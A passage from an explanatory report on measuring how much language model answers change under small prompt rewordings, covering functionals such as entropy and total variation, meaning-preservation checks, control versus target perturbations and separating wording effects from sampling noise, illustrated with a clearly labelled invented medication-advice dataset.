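# Measuring how language model outputs vary when the prompt is changed slightly: embedding stability, norm-consistency and task metrics

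## Output distributions, small prompt changes and the choice of a functional

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, producing an answer to a user's request, or prompt. People who deploy these models want to know how much a typo, a synonym or a different layout in the prompt affects the answer. Such small changes often alter it. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.1% of them.

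Measuring a model's stability requires choosing the rewordings, the number of answers to collect, and a rule for turning those answers into a number. The rule limits what the number can show, and different rules applied to the same answers can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model is stable.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_L, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

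p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, x)

Each sampled token conditions the later ones, so a chance difference early in an output affects the rest of it. An answer that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to justify a yes.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token is "No" with probability 0.8 and "Yes" with probability 0.2. The same scores give 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should return the same answer every time, but in practice it may not. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) asked three models questions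 about home surveillance videos and noted that one of them, Claude, was not deterministic even at temperature 0. They ran every prompt three times per video, even at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2.

If a model is asked a question once in each of two wordings, any difference between the answers may come from random sampling, because each answer is only one of many the model could have given. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) raises this problem with comparing single answers, which it describes as a common approach.

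Suppose a model recommends treatment A in 70% of its answers and treatment B in the rest, and rewording the prompt has no effect. If a tester compares one answer from each prompt, the two will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the rewording instead has a very large effect, reversing the proportions so that A falls to 30%, they will disagree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Whether the two answers agree or disagree, the tester therefore learns very little about which case is real.

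In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use LMs for open-ended work. One complained that a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B. A single output also can't show how often a model repeats itself. When Reif and colleagues asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the figures were called Elara.

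### Distributions, perturbations and functionals

A tester therefore needs to compare the whole range of answers before and after the change. The *output distribution* is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible answers to one prompt under fixed sampling settings. The settings must be fixed because changing them changes every probability, as the temperature example shows. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, warns that repeated sampling at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by producing tokens that the model would not normally produce.

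A *prompt perturbation* is a small change to a prompt, such as a paraphrase, a typo or a new format, and a *wording* is any version of the prompt, including the original. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formally defines a perturbed prompt as a random draw from a set of prompts close to the original. The perturbation counts as meaning-preserving if it leaves the probabilities of the prompt's possible interpretations roughly unchanged. Under this definition, whether a perturbation preserves meaning doesn't depend on the model, so the tester has to establish it separately.

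A *functional* is a rule that turns one output distribution, or a pair of them, into a single number. Mathematicians use the word for a function whose input is itself a function. Here, the input is an output distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible answer.

Some functionals take one distribution. The share of answers that recommend treatment A is a mean. Entropy measures spread:

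H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Other functionals take a pair and return a distance. A simple one is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

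Computing a functional separately for each output distribution and subtracting the results often works for a mean, but it can also miss a change completely. If the model recommends A 90% of the time and B 10% under one wording, and A 10% and B 90% under another, the entropy is 0.33 in both cases (with natural logarithms). The difference in entropy is therefore zero, even though the advice has practically reversed. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.8, but it would be 0.8 whether the advice had become safer or more dangerous. Yang and colleagues add a regression coefficient to their distances for this reason, because the coefficient shows the direction of a shift as well as its size.

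Two sensible functionals can disagree about the same pair of output distributions. Suppose a small prompt change lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 and raises that of "no" from 0.05 to 0.15. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes, is zero because "yes" is still the model's preferred answer, while total variation is 0.10. Both measures are correct. The flip rate is enough for someone who acts only on the preferred answer, but someone who serves a million users by sampling would see the rate of "no" triple.

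A single score can combine a functional of pairs of distributions with a functional of one distribution. Hiremath and Hiremath define a model's sensitivity at a prompt as the average divergence between its output distribution there and its output distributions at the perturbed prompts. They then subtract a multiple of the entropy of the output distribution at the original prompt. The result is positive when the answers change more than the model's own uncertainty accounts for.

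### Why the choice is unavoidable

Without a functional, comparing two output distributions directly would mean listing the probability of every possible answer, which is infeasible. Rauba and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary V and answers of L tokens, there are |V|^L possible answers. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, that is 10^500.

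Sampling avoids the need to enumerate every possible output, but the tester must still choose a functional. Suppose a tester collects twenty paragraph-long answers under each of two wordings. Very likely no two of the forty texts are identical, so a literal comparison would show no overlap between the samples and give a total variation of 1, the maximum. The result would be the same if the tester had run one wording twice.

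Most differences between texts do not matter. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two answers that both recommend targeted radiation therapy, one in the passive voice and one in the active. The strings differ, and the model may assign them different probabilities, but a patient would get the same treatment. A useful comparison has to treat such answers as equivalent, so someone has to decide which differences count. Statistical methods cannot determine which ones, since a pharmacist and a copy editor would group the same answers differently.

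In practice, most functionals work in two steps. The tester first replaces each answer with something simpler (a label, a vector or a score), then summarises the results with a mean, a spread or a distance. The second step cannot recover information lost in the first. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, which works on similarities between answers and accepts any non-negative functional for the comparison. If their test finds nothing, they conclude only that it detected no shift under the chosen similarity; the underlying distributions may still differ.

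There is no neutral default, because text has no agreed units of variation. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues described asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all with a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The interviewees could not say in general whether such outputs are similar, but they agreed on the features they cared about: the typical output, the spread, the points at which outputs diverge, and the outliers. An average can hide outliers, since one dangerous answer among twenty moves the mean by only 0.05 when each answer is scored 0 or 1.

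### Three families of functionals

*Embedding stability* is the average similarity between embeddings of answers, within one wording of a prompt or across wordings. An embedding is a vector that a separate encoder model computes from a text, intended to place texts with similar meanings close together. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, as one of the usual ways to check whether a paraphrase has changed an answer's meaning. Embedding stability does not measure whether the answers are right, and it can stay high when a one-word change reverses the advice.

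*Norm-consistency* is the degree to which answers follow the same rule, or give the same normative verdict, when the prompt is reworded. It does not depend on parts of the answer unrelated to the rule, or on whether the rule is a good one.

A *task metric*, such as accuracy, scores answers against a known right answer or a task requirement. It does not capture changes in output that leave the score the same, and researchers dispute how much of the prompt sensitivity measured this way is real. Sadrieh (2026) notes in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that averaging the scores for each wording can also hide large swings on individual questions, because newly wrong answers offset newly right ones when the wording changes.

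On real models, a consistency measure can improve while a task metric gets worse. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model before and after training on moral arguments that the model itself rewarded. Reversing the order of two options flipped the verdict in 14.3% of pairs before the training and in 6.6% after it. Accuracy on a separate set of fables with an unambiguous moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4% over the same training. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, found no direct relation between accuracy and consistency across eleven models.

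A tester also can't assume that a consistency metric matches people's judgments of consistency. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared existing metrics, mostly based on resampled answers or the model's internal probabilities, with people's ratings in a user study (n = 2,976) and found that the metrics generally matched the ratings poorly.

### What norm-consistency means here

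"Norm-consistency score" has no settled definition in the literature, and neither does "consistency" itself. Novikova and colleagues found that some authors coin their own definition of consistency, some use a very broad one and others give none, and that some of the definitions contradict each other.

Part of the confusion arises because "norm" can mean either a rule of conduct or, in mathematics, the length of a vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses the mathematical sense and reports how steady the lengths of a model's internal vectors are from token to token. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) does concern social norms, but its rubric rates how well a norm written by a model matches a reference norm, on a scale from 0 to 4, and does not measure the effect of rewording a prompt.

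Three other studies come closer to measuring norm-consistency. Jain and colleagues use "norm inconsistency" for the application of different norms in similar situations. In one case, GPT-4 found no crime in a video but recommended calling the police when asked about the same video in a separate prompt. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges to score, among other things, whether the action a model chooses coheres with the rule it states, so it measures agreement within a single answer. Bonagiri and colleagues come closest. They paraphrase a moral question, infer a "rule of thumb" from each of the model's answers and test whether the rules are equivalent by comparing their embeddings. Their score therefore combines a norm-consistency measure with an embedding measure.

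This section uses "norm-consistency" in the narrow sense given above, which requires a norm written down in advance, several wordings of one prompt, and a person or automated system to label each answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes a small paraphrase test of this kind, which checks whether a model returns the same yes-or-no verdict for both versions of a scenario. Five model families did so in 90% to 100% of cases, but the test used only ten pairs of scenarios.

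This kind of consistency matters most when there is no answer key. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is undefined for many normative questions, so a change in verdict cannot be dismissed as ordinary error around a known answer. However, a model that breaks the norm every time, under every wording, is perfectly norm-consistent, so the score needs to be reported alongside the rate of compliance.

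### The running example

One invented data set serves for all the calculations that follow. The model, the answers and the counts are all made up.

A user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The norm is that the answer must advise against it unless a doctor agrees. "Avoid it unless your doctor has approved it" follows the norm, while "Yes, a low dose is fine for a few days" violates it. The tester prepares five wordings of the question, with the original as wording 1, and collects 20 answers to each under the same sampling settings.

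| Wording (invented data) | Answers | Answers that comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

Because the norm is also what the task requires, the same labels can be used for both the task metric and norm-consistency. The task metric measures how many answers comply, and norm-consistency measures how evenly they comply across wordings. Embedding stability is computed from the texts instead. The example assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, but real labels may contain some, whether they come from people or an LLM judge.

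## Choosing the perturbations and checking that they preserve meaning

A robustness score applies only to the prompt changes the tester tried. In the invented ibuprofen data, the compliance rate stays at 0.8 or above under wordings 1 to 4 and drops to 0.5 under wording 5. A tester who stopped after wording 4 would have called the model fairly stable. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kinds of change.

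Hiremath and Hiremath concede that no set of perturbations suits every use of their sensitivity score, and they advise testers to choose the changes they expect in their own field. For a medical chatbot, those would include misspelt drug names and anxiously worded questions.

### Families of perturbation

The table gives one example from each common family. The original question, wording 1, is "Can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?"

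| Family | Example | Wording in the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Can I take ibuprofne witha blood thinner?" | 2 |
| Formatting | "Question: can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" | 3 |
| Paraphrase | "Is it safe to use ibuprofen while on a blood thinner?" | 4 |
| Tone | "Surely it's fine to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" | 5 |
| Length | "I have a question about two medicines. One is ibuprofen and the other is a blood thinner. Can I take them together?" | none |
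| Point of view | "Can my patient take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" | none |

Researchers need more than the name of a perturbation family to repeat a test, because "typos" could mean one slip or ten. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give procedures exact enough to copy. To make typos, their program selects up to k words of at least three letters and inserts, drops, swaps or replaces a character in each. Any new character comes from a neighbouring key. For surface changes, the program doubles a space, deletes the space after a full stop, flips the case of one letter or adds a punctuation mark. For paraphrases, a language model replaces exactly k words with equivalents. They run each procedure with k equal to 1, 2 and 3 to vary the severity.

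Even trivial changes to a prompt can reverse the answer. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) asked Llama2-chat (13B) whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model wrongly said yes, but it said no when they either removed the question mark or typed the question in capitals. They ran the model at temperature 0, so random sampling is an unlikely explanation.

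The evidence does not give a stable ranking of perturbation families by harm, so it does not support testing only the most harmful one. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that paraphrases reduce the performance of Llama3 (70B) more than superficial changes do on all three of their datasets, but their figures for PopQA, a set of factual questions, show the opposite. Accuracy there fell from 0.37 to 0.32 under superficial changes and only to 0.34 under paraphrases. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension set, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.88 under superficial changes and to 0.85 under paraphrases. Adding an irrelevant passage to the BoolQ text, which is a change of length, also lowered accuracy by only about 0.01.

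Liu and Chu found that typos moved a model's hidden states (its internal vectors for the prompt) the most and paraphrases the least. However, they measured this in small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a large shift in hidden states does not necessarily change the answer.

There is less evidence on tone. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites work by Salinas and Morstatter on eleven classification tasks, in which adding a polite phrase or extra whitespace changed predictions.

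### Averaging over perturbations or searching for the worst

Once the tester has a set of perturbations, there are two obvious ways to summarise their effect: take the average or take the worst case. Hiremath and Hiremath's sensitivity is an average. In their notation, a *perturbation distribution* Π_ε(· | x) gives a probability to each prompt x′ within a distance ε of the original prompt x, and the sensitivity at x is:

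S(x; ε) = E over x′ drawn from Π_ε(· | x) of D( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

Here D measures how far apart the two output distributions are, using a metric such as total variation. In practice, the tester draws K perturbed prompts and averages the K divergences. Hiremath and Hiremath report that K = 4 ranks prompts in almost the same order as a much larger K (a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for K = 1), but they don't name the models or datasets used for these figures.

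Keeping a perturbation within distance ε does not guarantee that it preserves meaning. If the tester measures distance in changed characters, "I am now on a blood thinner" is one character away from "I am not on a blood thinner", while a good paraphrase may be thirty characters away.

To compute S for the invented data, we reduce every answer to "complies" or "violates". The total variation between wording 1 and another wording is then the difference in their compliance rates, which is 0 for wordings 2 and 4, 0.1 for wording 3 and 0.4 for wording 5. Some of this may be sampling noise, since there are only 20 answers per wording. If all four perturbations are equally likely, S is 0.125. If instead only 5% of perturbed questions look like wording 5 and the other three kinds share the rest equally, S drops to about 0.05, although the model and its answers are the same.

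The worst case is 0.4 under either weighting. It does depend on how many wordings the tester tried, because each additional wording can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. A worst-case figure means little unless the tester also reports how many wordings they tried and how they chose them.

The average describes what a typical user will see if the weights match real use. The maximum is better when one bad answer is intolerable, but it is much more sensitive to mistakes in the perturbation set. If one of 100 rewordings accidentally changes the question's meaning, it can move the average total variation by at most 0.01, but it can determine the maximum on its own. An automated search makes this worse because it looks for prompts that change the output a lot, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that.

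An average also cannot substitute for the worst case. Hiremath and Hiremath state a theorem that their score, which is built on S, bounds the worst-case risk. Their proof first derives a bound containing the largest divergence, then replaces that divergence with the average. The average is never larger than the maximum, so the second bound does not follow from the first. In the invented data, that step would replace a maximum of 0.4 with an average of 0.125.

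### Five ways to check meaning

The easiest way to preserve meaning is to use perturbations that should be harmless by construction, such as doubling a space, which cannot turn one drug into another. Typos are less safe because a single wrong letter can change "now" to "not", and a slip in a drug name can produce the name of a different drug. The tester can exclude names, numbers and negations from the random edits to protect them.

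Paraphrases have no such guarantee, so many testers compute a similarity between the original and the rewording and keep the pairs above a cut-off. A figure such as 0.85 sounds strict, but its meaning depends entirely on the metric. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a widely used metric that matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using embeddings that take context into account. In theory the score runs from −1 to 1. In practice the values crowd into a narrow band, so the paper proposes a rescaling:

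rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of randomly matched sentences.

An example on PyPI's page for the metric's software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, implies that b is about 0.83 for English with the RoBERTa-large encoder, because a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling. Two unrelated English sentences therefore score about 0.83 on average, and a raw score of 0.85 becomes only about 0.11 once rescaled. In a forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" get a raw score of 0.8612, which would pass a 0.85 cut-off.

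Before choosing a cut-off, a tester should score some unrelated pairs with the same encoder. Scoring a few related pairs that differ in meaning, like the "now" and "not" pair, is also useful, because rescaling is a linear transformation and won't change how they rank against the other pairs.

A similarity score averaged over words can rank a change of meaning above a faithful paraphrase. In "I am now on a blood thinner, can I take ibuprofen?", swapping "now" for "not" leaves ten of the eleven words unchanged. If those ten score 0.98 and the changed word scores 0.60 (invented figures), the average is still 0.95. A faithful paraphrase changes many more words and may well score lower, in which case no cut-off can keep the paraphrase and reject the negation. Changes of time ("I was on a blood thinner last year") and severity ("I had a major bleed" for "I had a minor bleed") go undetected for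 the same reason. Embeddings of whole sentences have a similar weakness because they largely reflect the topic, which all these sentences share.

Alkaeed selected rewordings by cosine similarity but concedes that such metrics may miss negation, timing and disease stage. One of the paper's examples of a synonym swap replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", which is close in topic but names an instrument rather than a procedure.

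A third check uses natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The tester requires entailment in both directions, because a text can entail another that omits some of its details. For example, "I take warfarin" entails "I take a blood thinner", but the reverse does not hold because there are other blood thinners, so the check rejects this pair. Questions don't fit this check well because they assert nothing. For the ibuprofen question, the tester could first restate each wording as a claim, such as "The user takes a blood thinner and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe".

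The two remaining checks are an LLM judge, which answers yes or no to whether the meaning is the same, and a human audit. The judge can apply detailed criteria to thousands of pairs, but it may miss the same differences in meaning as the model that wrote the rewordings. Human experts are slower, and testers usually use their judgments as the standard for assessing the other checks.

### A clinical study that filters by entailment

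*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) combines the last three checks. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, which gave 2,000 candidate rewordings. The ten ways included expanding abbreviations, changing active voice to passive, reframing the question, and replacing clinical terms with lay ones. The model's instructions prohibited changing negation, timing, severity, doses or numbers. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

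Three NLI models then compared each rewording with its original. A rewording passed if at least two of the three gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, with a low probability of contradiction. This threshold is a classifier probability and isn't comparable to a similarity score of 0.85. Of the 2,000 candidates, 1,776 passed. Two LLM judges rejected 23 of those. One clinician, who had reviewed the whole set without seeing the judges' verdicts, reinstated 8 of the 23, leaving 1,761 rewordings in the final set.

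The clinician's audit is good evidence that few bad rewordings passed the filter, though it reflects only one person's judgment. Nobody audited the 224 candidates that the NLI models rejected. Some may have been valid rewordings that strayed far from the original text. If so, the filter removed some of the harder tests, and the models may look more stable than they are.

The study tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general-purpose and some adapted to medicine. Instead of sampling answers, it read the probabilities that each model gave to the options A to E and took the highest. The results are therefore free of sampling noise, but they cover only the model's preferred option. Alkaeed and colleagues define three metrics:

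| Metric | What it measures | Range across models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) | Share of rewordings for which the chosen option differs from the original choice | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Confidence variation (ΔC) | Average absolute change in the probability of the chosen option | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Worst-case instability (WCI) | Share of questions on which at least one wording is answered correctly and at least one wrongly | 15% to 37% |

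MVS is a flip rate averaged over rewordings, while WCI is based on whether any rewording causes a failure, so the same model can look much more stable on one than on the other. On DiagnosisQA, one of the two datasets, LLaMA3.1-8B changed its choice on 7% of rewordings, but for 20% of the questions at least one rewording changed whether its answer was right.

However, WCI ignores switches from one wrong option to another, so a weak model can look robust. The lowest WCI in the study, 15%, was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the other dataset, MedQA, where the model got only 29% of the original questions right.

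Reframing the question was among the most disruptive rewordings. Replacing clinical terms with lay ones was also disruptive, especially on MedQA, while abbreviations and passive voice generally had less effect. Confidence was a poor guide to stability, because a model could switch to a different answer option and remain about as confident.

Medical training did not reliably make models more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared medical models with general ones of the same family and size in 14 pairings. Only one difference in MVS was significant at the 5% level, and in that pairing the medical model was less stable. With 14 tests and no correction for multiple testing, one such result is about what chance would produce.

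Numerical precision also affected the scores. The main results come from models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. At full precision, LLaMA3.1-8B had an MVS of 0.03 on DiagnosisQA instead of 0.07, and a WCI of 12% instead of 20%. Most models changed less than this, but anyone comparing two stability scores should check that the models were run at the same precision.

### Control and target perturbations

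A changed answer should count against the model only if the answer should have stayed the same. A *control perturbation* should leave the answer unchanged, while a *target perturbation* should alter it. Alkaeed and colleagues discuss CheckList, a framework for testing language software, which similarly distinguishes invariance tests from directional tests.

Wording 4, "Is it safe to use ibuprofen while on a blood thinner?", is a control perturbation. If the model advises against ibuprofen under wording 1 and approves it under wording 4, at least one of the answers is wrong.

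"I stopped my blood thinner a year ago. Can I take ibuprofen?" is an example of a target perturbation. The reason for the warning is gone, so the advice should change. A model that still tells the user to avoid ibuprofen because of the blood thinner is wrong, even though its answer is stable.

Hiremath and Hiremath call this second mistake an invariance failure, and they acknowledge that their score does not detect it. Any measure that uses only control perturbations will also miss it. A model that replied "Ask your doctor" to every question would get a perfect stability score on them. Testing both target and control perturbations avoids this problem. It also lets the tester judge the functional itself by how often it reacts to target perturbations (its true positive rate) and to control perturbations (its false positive rate).

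For target perturbations, the tester must also write down the expected direction of the change. An answer that moves from "avoid it" to "double the dose" has changed, but not in the way the new facts require.

### When the boundary is disputed

Some perturbations don't fit clearly into either category. Wording 5, "Surely it's fine to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?", has the same medical facts and bleeding risk as wording 1. If only those facts matter, it is a control perturbation, and the drop in compliance to 0.5 is a serious failure. But the wording also shows that the user expects a yes, so a good answer might reasonably include a firmer warning or explain why the belief is mistaken.

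Specifying which part of the answer must stay fixed resolves this problem. The norm in the running example concerns the verdict, so the verdict must stay the same when the tone changes, but the manner of the reply may vary. This also affects the choice of functional. A measure based on verdicts would ignore a firmer warning, whereas one based on the similarity of whole texts might count it as instability. Alkaeed and colleagues cite work by Yun and others in which positive and negative framings of a medical question led to contradictory answers from the same clinical evidence, a difference that is hard to attribute to politeness alone.

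Changes in point of view are harder to judge. "Can my patient take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" suggests that a clinician is asking. The norm has an exception for when a doctor agrees, and here the doctor may be the one asking. A detailed answer about dose and monitoring could be appropriate for this reader but dangerous for the user in wording 1. "Can my mother take it?" raises a different problem because it hints at the patient's age. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* changes the narrator of a moral dilemma, which may also change the facts. Lay vocabulary can also hint at who is asking, but this didn't matter in the clinical study because a multiple-choice question has the same right option whoever asks it.

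Hiremath and Hiremath's definition of a meaning-preserving perturbation does not settle these cases, because it depends on how readers may interpret the prompt. People disagree about whether the speaker's identity is part of that interpretation.

The tester should therefore label each perturbation as control, target or disputed before looking at any answers. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards by deciding that the wording had changed the meaning. Results for the disputed perturbations can go on a separate line. In the invented data, the average total variation from wording 1 is 0.125 if wording 5 counts as a control perturbation and 0.03 if it doesn't. Reporting both figures shows how much of the apparent instability depends on that decision.

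## Separating the effect of wording from sampling noise

In the invented data, wording 1 produced 18 compliant answers out of 20 and wording 3 produced 16. This difference could come from sampling noise rather than formatting, because a model that complies 90% of the time will give 16 or fewer compliant answers in about 13% of batches of 20, even with an unchanged prompt. To measure the effect of the wording, the tester has to estimate how much the answers would have varied anyway and subtract it.

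### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the score of one answer, 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't. Let W be the wording, drawn at random from the tester's set. Write μ_W for the average score under wording W and μ for the average over all wordings. The distance of any answer from the overall average then has two parts:

Y − μ = (Y − μ_W) + (μ_W − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of Y on the left. On the right it gives the average of each squared part, plus a cross term, 2(Y − μ_W)(μ_W − μ). The cross term averages to zero, because within any one wording the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero. The result is the *law of total variance*:

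Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

The first term is the *within-wording variance*, which comes from repeated sampling, and the second is the *between-wording variance*, which comes from changing the wording. For a score of 0 or 1 with compliance rate p, the within-wording variance is p(1 − p).

| Wording (invented data) | Rate p | p(1 − p) | (p − 0.8)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
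| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.136 | 0.024 |

The total variance is 0.136 + 0.024 = 0.16, which equals the variance of a single yes-or-no score with rate 0.8 (0.8 × 0.2). Wording accounts for 0.024 of this, or 15%.

That 15% means that knowing the wording removes only 15% of the uncertainty about a single answer. The share can be this small even when wording matters, because single yes-or-no answers are very noisy. The share also depends on the temperature. It would rise if a lower temperature made the answers to each wording more uniform without changing the gaps between wordings. The standard deviation between wordings, here about 0.15, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the compliance rate.

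### Correcting for a finite number of answers

The table treats the five rates as exact, but each comes from only 20 answers. Even if all five wordings had the same true rate, the observed rates would differ. The variance of the observed rates therefore overstates the between-wording variance by the sampling error of a rate, which is the within-wording variance divided by the number of answers:

observed variance of the rates ≈ between-wording variance + within-wording variance / n

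The table also divides by 5, which is right only if these five wordings are the only ones of interest. If they stand for a larger set, the usual sample variance divides by 4 instead, giving 0.12 / 4 = 0.03. The sampling error is 0.136 / 19, or about 0.007. The divisor is 19 because p(1 − p) computed from 20 answers slightly underestimates the true variance. Subtracting the sampling error from 0.03 leaves a variance of about 0.023, which is a standard deviation of 0.15.

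The corrected figure is close to the original 0.024 only because the two adjustments nearly cancel. They wouldn't cancel with fewer answers. With two answers per wording, the expected variance of the observed rates would be about 0.094, and three-quarters of it would be sampling error.

Almost all of the 0.023 comes from wording 5. The sample variance of the other four rates is 0.0025, less than their estimated sampling error of 0.0057, so the corrected estimate for those four is about −0.003. A variance can't be negative, so the tester would report zero and conclude that wordings 1 to 4 give no evidence of a wording effect.

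### The noise floor

Many robustness reports count flips, so there is no variance to decompose. The equivalent correction for a flip count uses the *noise floor*, the amount by which answers differ when the same wording is run again.

Suppose a wording has compliance rate p, and the tester runs it twice. The answers disagree if only the first complies or only the second does, and each case has probability p(1 − p). The expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), twice the within-wording variance. For wording 1, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

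For two wordings with rates p and q, the same reasoning gives p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Between wordings 1 and 5 that is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. This expression can be rearranged to separate the two causes:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms are the average of the two wordings' noise floors. Only the last depends on the gap between the rates.

| Comparison (invented data) | Expected disagreement | Average noise floor | Due to the gap in rates |
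|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 with itself | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wording 1 with 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wording 1 with 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Wording 1 with 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wording 1 with 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

A tester who asks each question once and compares wordings 2 to 5 with the original should expect a flip rate of 28%, but sampling alone accounts for 24 of those 28 percentage points. The average also hides the one real problem, because it includes wordings 2 and 4, which each have a flip rate of 18% despite having no effect.

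The result also depends on which wording is rerun to measure the noise floor. Wording 5 has a noise floor of 0.50, so two runs of it disagree as often as a run of wording 5 and a run of wording 1. A tester who reruns only wording 1, the original, would subtract its floor of 0.18 from 0.50 and attribute the remaining 0.32 to the perturbation. Half of that comes from the gap in compliance rates, and the other half arises because wording 5 makes the answers less predictable. Both are effects of the wording, and reporting both floors makes it possible to separate them.

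The same idea works for free text, where two answers are rarely identical or opposed. Rauba and colleagues compare the similarities between answers to the original and changed prompts against a baseline of similarities among repeated answers to the original prompt.

### Dividing a budget between wordings and repeats

Suppose a tester can afford 100 answers to the ibuprofen question. With K wordings and n answers to each, the variance of the estimated average compliance rate is:

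between-wording variance / K + within-wording variance / (K × n)

K × n is fixed at 100, so the second term is the same however the tester divides the answers. The first term shrinks as K grows. The best way to estimate the average is therefore to use as many wordings as possible and ask each one once.

With only one answer per wording, we can't tell whether answers differ because of the wording or because of sampling noise, so estimating the wording effect requires sampling each wording several times. The table uses the corrected variances from the invented data. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error, and the last column relies on a rough normal approximation.

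| Wordings × answers each | Standard error of the average rate | Standard error of the between-wording variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 0.077 | 0.021 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.041 | cannot be estimated |

The running example's design, with five wordings and 20 answers each, does badly on both counts. Its estimate of the between-wording variance is 0.023 with a standard error of 0.021, so the true value could plausibly be near zero or twice as large. Twenty wordings with five answers each would have given a better estimate from the same number of answers, though still not a precise one.

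In published experiments, too, new wordings worked better than repeats. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) used the spread of a model's answers to predict whether it would get trivia questions right. The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer shows more spread than a right one (50% is guessing). With six answers per question from GPT-3.5, the score on the TriviaQA dataset was 79.0% when all six came from one wording and 84.9% when each came from a different paraphrase. With twelve answers, the best score was 87.4%, from four paraphrases with three answers each. For the base version of Llama 2, the gain on TriviaQA was less than one point. These are old models, and predicting errors is a different task from measuring robustness.

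For a benchmark with many questions, there is a third way to spend the money. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. Leaving out the terms for temperature and choice of model, it is:

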